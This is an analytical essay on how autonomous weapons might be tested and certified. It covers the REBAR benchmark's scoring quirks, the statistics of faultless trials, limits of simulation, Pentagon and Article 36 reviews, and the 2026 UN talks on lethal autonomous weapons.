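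The letters stand for ethical abilities beyond the law. "A" is for double intention, the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers must try to reduce civilian harm and accept some sacrifice to do so. "B" is for honour, and "D" is for helping soldiers with painful choices, such as what to do about a child who is fighting. "C" is for assurance about *jus ad bellum*, which concerns whether the war itself is just. A weapon test seems unlikely to establish that. The reference to *jus ad bellum* may be a slip, because Arkin and colleagues otherwise emphasise *jus post bellum*, including whether an attack will turn the next generation into enemies.

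Scoring law separately from ethics prevents good marks for honour from offsetting illegal conduct. But part of "A" is already law, since attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. An army that treated "A" as optional could end up treating that legal duty as optional too. Scores above one are also awkward. A robot might spare more civilians than the law requires, but extra care on nine streets would not make an unlawful attack on the tenth lawful.

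Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an armed aerial drone that may attack enemy convoys inside set zones. The drone finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a lone taxi to the south. Testers would first rate the difficulty of the case and the weapon's capability, as shown by its design and testing records. They would then simulate many variants of the mission and combine both ratings with the weapon's behaviour in the simulations to produce a final score. There is no formula yet for combining the three and there are no test results, so it is unclear how far a good design record could make up for bad behaviour near the hospital.

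### How REBAR works

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, provides both a formula and a test. It very probably came out of the ASIMOV programme, since DARPA funded it, several of its developers work at Kitware, and it uses the programme's vocabulary.

The developers broke the five principles down into 43 key attributes, and the attributes into 121 behaviours. They then broke the behaviours down into 135 observables, which a computer can check in simulation records. For example, the attribute of object detection includes the behaviour of detecting objects that matter to the task, which includes the observable of detecting a specific vehicle. The same observable can count towards several principles.

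A user then describes a mission in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into settings for a simulator. Other software varies those settings, for example by adding fog, weakening the GPS signal or placing more bystanders near the target. This can produce tens of thousands of versions of the mission. The autonomous system carries out each version in the simulator, which logs what the system detected and decided.

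Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the conditions and not on how well the system copes with them. In the example table for a drone that has to spot vehicles, time of day, rain, fog and altitude each have a rating, and the difficulty is the lowest of these. A drone flying at 3,000 metres, five hours from solar noon, with rain at level 1 and fog at level 2, faces a difficulty of 20, because the rain is rated 20 and the other conditions are rated higher.

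Using the easiest condition is a precaution, so that a success certifies the drone only up to the least demanding part of the test. But it can give odd results. By the same table, a dry, fog-free flight at four in the morning would have a difficulty of only 10, however high the drone flew. Someone who wanted to know whether the drone worked in the dark would have to look at night flights separately.

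The system passes or fails each observable. To pass on vehicle detection, for example, the drone must detect the vehicle in half of the camera frames that show it, with a confidence of at least 35 per cent each time. If the system passes, its score is the observable's difficulty, adjusted by up to four points for how well it did; if it fails, it receives no score. The score for a behaviour is the lowest score among the observables that the system passed, and the score for a key attribute is the lowest among its behaviours.

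Each score comes with a "confidence" value, which is the share of observables the system passed. The word misleadingly sounds like a measure of how sure the testers are of the score. A confidence of 50 per cent means only that the system did half of what it should have done.

### A failure that raises the score

In a worked example by Diller and colleagues, a key attribute depends on two behaviours. Behaviour 1 has two observables, of difficulty 30 and 80, and Behaviour 2 has one, of difficulty 50. The system passes every observable in the first of two runs and fails only the easiest one in the second.

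| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable of difficulty 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Observable of difficulty 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Observable of difficulty 50 | Passed | Passed |
| Behaviour 1 | Score 30, confidence 100% | Score 80, confidence 50% |
| Behaviour 2 | Score 50, confidence 100% | Score 50, confidence 100% |
| Key attribute | Score 30, confidence 100% | Score 50, confidence 67% |

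In Run 1, the score for Behaviour 1 is 30, the lower of 30 and 80. In Run 2, the calculation excludes the failed observable, so the score is 80. The system did worse in Run 2, yet its score for the behaviour rose by 50 points and its score for the key attribute rose by 20. Averaged over both runs, the key attribute has a score of 40 and a confidence of 83 per cent.

Suppose the easy observable is noticing a person standing beside the target in an open street, and the hard one is spotting an enemy vehicle through thick fog. A drone that always passed all three observables would score 30 on the key attribute, while one that never noticed the bystander but passed the other two would score 50. A commander who compared only the scores would choose the second drone.

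Diller and colleagues chose the rule to track successes and failures separately, and it makes some sense as a record of the level at which the system succeeded. But it means a high score can indicate failure, and readers can tell only from the confidence value.

Even with both numbers, a serious failure can go unnoticed. In the example, confidence in the key attribute would be 67 per cent whichever of the three observables the drone failed, because they all count equally. If an overall result also counted each of the 135 observables equally, a drone that always failed just one, such as the check for bystanders, would still have a confidence above 99 per cent.

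The published formula also does not quite match the example. It defines confidence as the share of items one level down that have a score. Both behaviours in Run 2 have scores, so the formula would give the key attribute a confidence of 100 per cent, and the failure would not show. The example counts the observables instead, which gives a more sensible 67 per cent. Software based on the paper should follow the example.

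An army could avoid much of the problem by requiring a weapon to pass on some observables. A weapon that attacked people who were next to bystanders would then fail, however well it scored on everything else.

### The drone that marked targets near bystanders

To try out REBAR, Diller and colleagues tested a simulated four-rotor drone that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. They generated 215 versions of the simulation, which differed in the drone's direction of approach, how well the equipment was hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were.

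The drone was good at detecting objects and classifying both enemies and civilians, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when bystanders were near, even in low-difficulty configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that an army should not deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone did well on four of the five attributes tested, so a single average would probably have looked respectable. Reporting restraint near bystanders separately showed that recognising civilians and acting on that recognition are different abilities. Likewise, a manufacturer's figure for how well a ground robot classifies people would be little help in predicting whether it would hold fire when a resident stepped out beside a gunman.

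The result is weaker evidence about how hard it is to build such restraint into software. The drone marked a target after detecting it with enough confidence, from several angles and with the same label in consecutive frames. None of these conditions concerns who else is nearby, so the drone may have lacked a rule for bystanders. If so, engineers might fix much of the problem by adding a minimum distance. The test would still be useful, because it is much better to discover a missing rule in a simulator than in a town.

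The drone's results also cannot be applied to a ground robot. A drone can see both sides of a parked car from the air, while a robot with its camera a metre above the road may miss a child behind the car. A ground robot might therefore fail to recognise what the drone recognised easily, although it could stop and wait for a better view. The simulated drone marked targets, which leaves time for a person to check them before anyone fires. Even good results would come from a simulator, which may differ from a real street in ways that matter.

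DARPA's call allowed ground-to-ground cases, so a team could adapt the benchmark. The team would have to replace altitude with conditions such as rubble and doorways, and add observables for surrender and for wounded fighters. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that such work takes a lot of labour and needs experts in both robotics and the task. They also say that a simulation cannot measure how reliable a physical off switch is. A ground robot could therefore score well as "governable" before anyone had tested its off switch.

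### Who sets the pass marks

REBAR lets users change the difficulty tables. In the rainy flight above, rating the rain at 40 instead of 20 would raise the difficulty to 30, which is the rating for the fog. The drone would gain ten points without flying any better. Users may have good reasons for such changes, since rain affects some cameras more than others. Setting the pass marks takes similar judgement. Detecting a radar vehicle in half of the frames may be enough, but the same mark for a child in the street would let a robot pass while missing the child in half of the frames.

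Under DARPA's plan, the contractors would draft the levels and the scoring. Thresholds for the lower levels would follow after the first year, and thresholds for the higher levels after the second. A government team would check the benchmarks independently. An advisory group on ethics, law and society would comment throughout, but the plan gives it no power to reject a threshold.

Several of the contractors also make weapons. The New Republic quotes a philosopher from a rejected team who thought it absurd to pay Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on such weapons, was less surprised because he thought contractors already set those terms. DARPA plans to make the tools public, which would at least let outsiders rerun the tests with stricter pass marks. I think that would be a better safeguard than the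 advisory group, provided manufacturers also let outsiders test their software.

In Arkin's scheme, the lawyer who defines minimal compliance works for the armed force that wants the weapon. This doesn't necessarily make the baseline lax, since military lawyers do tell commanders that attacks would be unlawful. But the lawyer would still have to choose among standards that lead to different results, such as matching an average soldier or a good one.

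The rules used for scoring are also changing. DARPA listed compliance with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons among the harder cases for the second year. Once the Pentagon updates the directive, a weapon that passed under the old text might need a new test. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reports that American officials at the United Nations warned against global standards that might hamper innovation. Without a shared standard, countries could score the same robot differently.

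In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch doubts that the Pentagon will uphold meaningful safeguards. It notes that in February the department rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on the use of its products, including in fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about ASIMOV, but it is relevant to any benchmark with adjustable pass marks, because such a benchmark will protect civilians only if the people who adjust the marks want it to.

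### Whether anyone can score proportionality

DARPA's examples of what a benchmark might measure include a weapon's estimate of collateral damage and whether it used proportional force. Testers can check the estimate because they know how many people they placed in the simulated building. Test ports would also put the software's estimate on record, whereas investigators judging a human attacker have to reconstruct what the officer was thinking.

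That harm is hard to weigh against the military advantage because the two have no common unit. Destroying a convoy might decide a battle or make no difference to it, and the drone above the hospital may have no way to determine which. Arkin and colleagues avoid the problem by defining proportionality as using no more force than the objective requires. That is easier to test, but it is a different rule. The smallest missile that could destroy the convoy might still kill dozens of patients, which could make the attack unlawful.

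If a commander set a limit in advance, such as two expected civilian casualties, a test could show whether the weapon stayed within it, but not whether two was a defensible number for that target. Testers could also compare the weapon's choices with lawyers' judgments on a large set of simulated attacks. The lawyers would probably agree that bringing down a block of flats to kill one gunman is disproportionate, but they would agree much less about the convoy, and a single score would hide that disagreement. Proportionality tests could therefore catch gross violations, but passing them would provide little assurance in the cases where commanders most need guidance.

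Asaro goes further, telling The New Republic that ethics is not quantitative and that people develop moral character by making some poor decisions and learning from them. This is a good reason not to call a high-scoring robot ethical, but a weaker reason not to test it, since a count of how often a drone marks targets beside bystanders is useful whether or not the drone has moral character. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who was a visiting scholar at DARPA, said in the same article that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. Schwarz rejects the terms of the exercise, urging people in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) to ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons legally compliant.

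Evaluators could also score the people who use the weapon. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training software at West Point that gives cadets a situation, lets them choose which tasks to assign to autonomous weapons, and gives their decisions an ethical score. The training also covers what each weapon can and cannot do. Somebody still has to decide which answers earn a good score, but a cadet can question the result in class and explain, for example, why a convoy was or was not worth the risk to a hospital.

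## Why testing before deployment leaves doubt

A good test score, for a weapon or a cadet, covers only the situations the testers tried. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) compares autonomous systems with early bridges, which engineers often found easier to build than to work out how much weight they could carry. An army can test a bridge by driving heavier and heavier lorries across it, but it has no similar way to find out how a robot would treat everyone it might meet in a town, and the worst mistakes may be too rare to appear in any test.

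### How many faultless trials an army would need

Suppose that testers send a robot past actors playing civilians, and count a failure each time it fires on one. Let p be the unknown chance of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A dangerous robot would be unlikely to survive a long test, so the testers can rule out any value of p that would give it less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

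(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. If a team could stage 20 live trials a day, the test would take this long:

| To show fewer wrongful engagements than | Faultless trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
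|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 41 years |

If 50 robots each met 200 civilians a day, they would have 10,000 encounters in total. A rate of one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters would then mean ten a day, and even after 3,000 faultless trials, the army could not rule out nearly that many.

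A clean result can also be luck. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the manufacturer makes a trivial change after each failed test and tries again, the robot has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Testers should therefore count the failed attempts too.

Requiring a faultless test also rejects many acceptable robots. The imaginary checkpoint robot fired on four civilian cars in 10,000, which met the limit of five. To prove that it meets the limit with a faultless test, it would have to get through 6,000 civilian cars without firing on any, and it has only about a 9 per cent chance of doing so. Allowing some failures would require far more trials, because testers would have to tell a rate of four from a rate of five. If the robot failed at exactly its true rate, they would need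 about 140,000 trials, including 56 wrongful engagements, which is more than anyone could stage with real cars and drivers.

### Why 3,000 trials may count as 275

The rule of three applies only when trials are independent. On a real range, the same few actors walk past the same few buildings. A robot that recognises a pipe in one doorway will probably recognise it there again the next day, so the second trial adds little evidence.

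Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If testers run m trials at each place, and ρ measures how alike the results at one place tend to be (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then n trials are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 3,000 trials, 100 at each of 30 street corners, with a modest ρ of 0.1. The divisor is 10.9, so the trials are worth about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. If every trial at a corner always came out the same way, the test would be worth only 30 trials, and the bound would be nearly 1 in 10. Testers cannot work out ρ from a faultless test, because they need some failures to see whether failures cluster. They have to guess it from how the robot works or from earlier tests that went badly.

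Testing at more corners would help more than running more trials at each one. But a robot may also behave differently at night, in rain or in a crowd. If 300 of the 3,000 trials take place after dark, the bound for night-time is only 1 in 100, however well the robot does by day. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, five kinds of street and four sizes of crowd make 240 combinations. Showing fewer than one wrongful engagement in 1,000 for each combination separately would take 720,000 trials. Engineers can reasonably skip some combinations, because a robot that copes with heavy rain will probably cope with drizzle, but the trials do not prove this judgement about how the robot works.

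### From the test range to the street

These calculations apply only to the place where the testing happened. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI prototype can work in an operational setting, which is level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-point scale of technological readiness, and still fail when it meets something unlike its training data. Engineers can usually predict and reproduce mechanical failures, but an AI system's failures depend more on context, so a single field demonstration may miss them.

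Even a small share of unfamiliar situations can account for most of the harm. Suppose a robot wrongly fires in 1 of 10,000 familiar encounters and 1 of 50 unfamiliar ones, and that 5 per cent of its encounters in a new town are unfamiliar. It will then wrongly fire about 11 times in 10,000 encounters, and ten of those will be in unfamiliar ones. War produces many such situations, as when residents carry doors home to patch their walls, push relatives about in shopping trolleys or cook in the street because the gas is off.

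Enemies also make the calculation less reliable. The rule of three applies only if failures happen at random and at a steady rate, but an enemy who discovers what fools the robot can repeat it on purpose. A cloth pattern that confuses the camera once in 10,000 ordinary encounters could confuse it every time once fighters start hanging it from windows. They might even use it to make the robot shoot residents and so turn the town against the army. Testers should hire people to play the enemy, but those people will try only the tricks they can think of.

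Lost communications add many cases to test, because the link may fail while the robot is driving, tracking a man or firing, and each case calls for a different safe response. Stopping is sensible in an empty yard but may block an ambulance in a narrow street. A poor link can be worse than none, because an operator whose video is two seconds late may approve a shot at a doorway without seeing that a child has just stepped into it.

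Software updates make it unclear whether earlier tests still apply to the robot. At 20 trials a day, a test of 3,000 trials takes 150 days, so if the manufacturer updates the software every month, each new version will arrive before testing of the previous one is finished. Some earlier results may still apply. A new map display probably does not affect how the robot recognises weapons, but retraining the recognition software might change how it classifies any object. A robot that kept learning during a mission would be even harder to test, and Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly could not undergo the testing needed before an army could permissibly use them.

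Simulation makes large numbers of trials possible, and REBAR's software can produce tens of thousands of versions of a mission. But a simulation cannot show the effect of anything its designers left out. Suppose one real encounter in 2,000 involves something missing from the simulator, such as a man carrying a door on his back, and the robot always fires when this happens. A million simulated trials without a failure would suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million, while the true rate would be at least 500 in a million, more than 160 times higher. Simulation is good at finding failures, but a simulation without failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions.

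Operators also change between testing and war. Tate describes software that helped doctors find cancers in breast scans during controlled experiments. In ordinary clinics it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. Researchers have blamed a "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Soldiers on a test range also know that evaluators are watching, and they are probably rested and in no danger. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists things that might change their behaviour in war, including injuries, terrain, exhaustion and the death of a team leader. The soldier who then takes over the robot may never have trained on it.

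### What the rules require now

In the United States, the main testing rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 text requires developers to check the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Developers must retest the weapon after software changes. The reviews must also confirm that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force. This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

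Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive ones are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approvals when the military need is urgent, though the legal review still has to take place.

These demands are sensible, and several directly address the differences between testing and war. But the directive requires developers to minimise the chance and consequences of failure without specifying a failure rate or a number of trials. Two panels of officials could both follow the policy even if one accepted 300 faultless trials and the other insisted on 30,000.

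The other main safeguard is the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result.

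A lawyer reviewing a rifle can mostly consider what the bullet does to a body, since a soldier will choose whom to shoot. A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon also has to judge how the machine will choose, and most of the evidence for that comes from the tests. If 3,000 similar trials leave a failure rate of 1 in 90 possible, the legal opinion is subject to the same doubt. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Software that changes every month could then need a monthly legal review.

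The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent checks. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, and a smaller outside office can question fewer of their results.

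The need for such questions may be growing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 but did not release. The doctrine describes future AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

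During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He was discussing large general-purpose models, which have improved a great deal since then, and a ground robot might use smaller software built only to recognise people and weapons. He was also giving an opinion and cited no failure rate. His statement still deserves some weight, because a company usually has a commercial reason to say that its product is ready.

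### Arguing from more than test results

To address the shortage of proof, Tate proposes the assurance case, which engineers already use for safety and cybersecurity. It is a written argument, with evidence for every step, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. The argument has to cover all three parts of Tate's definition of trustworthiness: the system dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing harm, and its users dependably use it correctly.

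At the junction, the main claim might be that this robot, with this crew, can cover the street by day for ten minutes without exceeding the army's limit on wrongful engagements. Engineers could support part of this claim without thousands of trials. For example, if a steel stop prevents the gun from turning towards the hospital, they can inspect the stop. Another part might be that the software can distinguish pipes from rifles on streets it has never encountered. A commander who found only 300 trials supporting that part would know where the argument was weak.

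An assurance case only organises existing evidence. The people who write it usually want the army to accept the weapon, and a long document full of diagrams can look more convincing than it is. It needs readers with the time and independence to challenge it, and such readers were part of what the Pentagon's testing office lost in 2025.

Tate also stresses that different people need different evidence. The commander needs grounds for authorising the robot, the operator needs to know when to depend on it, Congress wants a reason to pay for it, and the public wants to believe that it serves national security within ethical limits. This list does not include residents of a town where the army might use the robot. In Tate's example of a self-driving car, however, the people whose trust matters include those who merely share the road. By the same reasoning, an assurance case for an armed robot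 should include an argument that a resident could accept.

### Certifying the crew with the machine

If the users are part of what makes a system trustworthy, the army should certify the soldiers and the machine together. Browne and Bailey propose five "gates" that a system must pass: alignment with the commander's goals and rules, justified confidence from testing, governance, data quality, and human readiness. Human readiness covers whether users understand the system's limits and whether there is clear doctrine on when the system may act alone. A system has to meet a minimum at each gate, so an excellent camera could not make up for an untrained crew.

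Joint certification would make some tests more accurate, but all of them would take longer. If one expert crew runs all 3,000 trials, the army learns a lot about that crew and little about others. Thirty ordinary crews running 100 trials each would be more informative, although each crew's results would still resemble one another. The certificate should also list the software version and the conditions, and lapse when either changes. A commander short of soldiers might then have to choose between an uncertified crew and no robot, which is uncomfortable but clearer than trusting whoever is free.

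Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for a different kind of certification in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). People would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the military would have to prove that the weapon can find and attack that target better than a human would. She thinks cruise missiles already meet this standard against buildings and bridges, which don't move. Moving targets are much harder. When she wrote, recognition software could fail to identify a school bus lying on its side, and objects in unusual positions are common on a battlefield.

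Software has improved greatly since then, but Cummings's examples also show why certifying only the weapon or only the target is not enough. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse. The weapon worked, but the certified target was wrong. In 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One inquiry counted 130 human errors behind the shootdown. If people perform that badly, "better than a human" may be an achievable standard. Cummings adds that the United States should stop protecting weapon makers from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a reason to test more thoroughly.

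### Releasing the robot in stages

An army could also collect evidence during the war itself. At first the robot's software would only record whom it would have attacked, while an operator made the real decisions. Then it might recommend targets, and later attack a narrow class of them on its own. The evidence would come from real people on real streets instead of actors on a range, and it could grow quickly. If Ukraine's ground robots carried out 500 combat missions a month with software that only recorded its choices, and met six people on each mission, the software would record 3,000 encounters a month.

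Few of the people in such a test would be civilians, because most residents have left the front. Testers would learn a good deal about how the robot handles soldiers in trenches but little about how it handles shoppers in a market. Often, nobody would know the right answer. People may also behave differently once the robot starts shooting by itself.

Monitoring after release finds a fault only once a robot has malfunctioned, perhaps by killing someone. Suppose an update raises the rate of wrongful engagements from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Fifty robots that each meet 100 civilians a day would wrongly attack about five civilians on the first day. The army could first install the update on one robot, with its software back in silent mode, and wait, but a unit under attack may not have time. Browne and Bailey would make continuing oversight part of readiness, because a system that was ready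 at deployment can become unready as its software or surroundings change.

### How limits reduce what testers must prove

An army can send a robot only where a mistake is unlikely to harm protected people, instead of proving that it is safe everywhere. The expected number of wrongful engagements on a mission is roughly the number of protected people the robot meets multiplied by the chance that it wrongly attacks each one. If the army will accept one wrongful engagement in 100 missions, the proof it needs depends heavily on where the robot goes.

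| Mission | Protected people present, on average | Highest acceptable failure rate | Faultless trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a busy street all day | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Covering a quiet junction for ten minutes | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Stopping tanks on a remote road | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |

The same robot could be impossible to approve for the first mission and easy to approve for the third. Limiting how a robot is used does more to make it approvable than any improvement in testing.

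The weakness is in the second column. An army that approves the robot for the remote road after 30 trials has shown only that it wrongly attacks fewer than one protected person in ten. If shelling drives a family of ten out of the town and along that road, the robot could be expected to attack one of them. Under these limits, the case for using the robot depends on the army's knowledge of where civilians are rather than on the robot's software. Civilians move most when fighting starts, which is also when the army is most likely to switch the robot on. Shorter missions help, because less can change in ten minutes than in a night.

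A limit on the number of attacks caps the wrongful ones, whatever the robot's failure rate and whoever has wandered into the street. If a robot has to stop and ask after two engagements, it can wrongly attack at most two targets each time someone activates it. Fifty robots with that limit could still make 100 wrongful attacks, so a commander would also need a limit for the whole group. The UN group's draft text says states should restrict the number of engagements, the type of target, the duration and the area.

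Limits also need hardware that enforces them. A timer inside the robot keeps working when the enemy jams the radio, but a map boundary works only while the robot can determine its position. If it navigates by satellite and someone interferes with the signal, it may leave its permitted area without detecting it.

Restricting the type of target may matter most. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. These objects stay military, whereas a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military target only while it carries them, and may be full of shoppers by the time the weapon finds it.

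The ICRC defends its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people on similar grounds. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering fighters. The ban would forbid some uses where no civilian was near, and armies that want autonomous robots with machine guns will call it too broad. But even an isolated trench contains protected people once a soldier there is wounded, so its number in the second column never stays close to zero for long.

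### What states agreed at the UN in 2026

States have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, and on September 4, 2026, after three years' work, the expert group adopted a report that way. Its chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a working definition, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

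The definition affects what counts as a limit on targets. In a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, the chairman explains that people choose a "specific group of targets" only when they pick out actual targets, such as a particular formation. A weapon is autonomous if people give it a category and it determines which objects fit. An operator who selected three men beside a well would therefore have chosen a specific group, but one who told the robot to attack armed men in the village would not.

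Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and said that each state would carry out legal reviews in its own way. Russia saw no convincing case for more restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

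By then, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on November 21. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that before the conference met, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

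The expert group now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the way to a binding treaty is "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. States have agreed on more of the substance than ever before, but neither a soldier sent out beside an autonomous robot in 2027 nor the residents will have a new treaty to rely on.

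### Whether control can replace trust

The diplomats in Geneva argued about control and hardly mentioned trust. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, McFarland found much the same in earlier talks. Some researchers who study organisations see control and trust as substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee less supervises more. If they are right, an army that cannot prove a robot trustworthy could control it more tightly instead.

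If a person decides whether to shoot, nobody has to show through testing that software can recognise a farmer with a rifle, but some forms of human control are weak. Cummings doubts that a person has meaningful control when launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or when watching a screen under extreme time pressure with the power to abort. A tired operator who approves whatever the software suggests has only nominal control. Cummings thinks people exercise the most meaningful control earlier, when they decide which targets to attack and under what conditions.

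Hepworth and colleagues object that control is too restrictive for robots that can do more by themselves, because it assumes that people will manage every small step. They prefer "meaningful human command", modelled on the way many Western armies work. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. Armies can do this because commanders trust their subordinates to use their initiative sensibly. Commanders would need to trust a robot in the same way when it has to interpret an order in a situation that nobody foresaw, which is where tests provide the least support for that trust.

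McFarland suggests that the law should set firm limits without dictating how engineers meet them, and that designers should make sure operators have to trust the machine only inside those limits. This approach uses control to support trust, and it suits the number of trials that testers can run. Soldiers would still depend on the timer, the steel stop on the gun and the switch that turns the robot off, but testers can check these far more thoroughly than they can check the robot's judgement. They could press the switch 3,000 times in a day, in mud and cold and with the radio jammed, and a failure would be obvious. A person would still decide whether a man in a doorway is a fighter, and might be wrong, but could at least find out who lives in the house.
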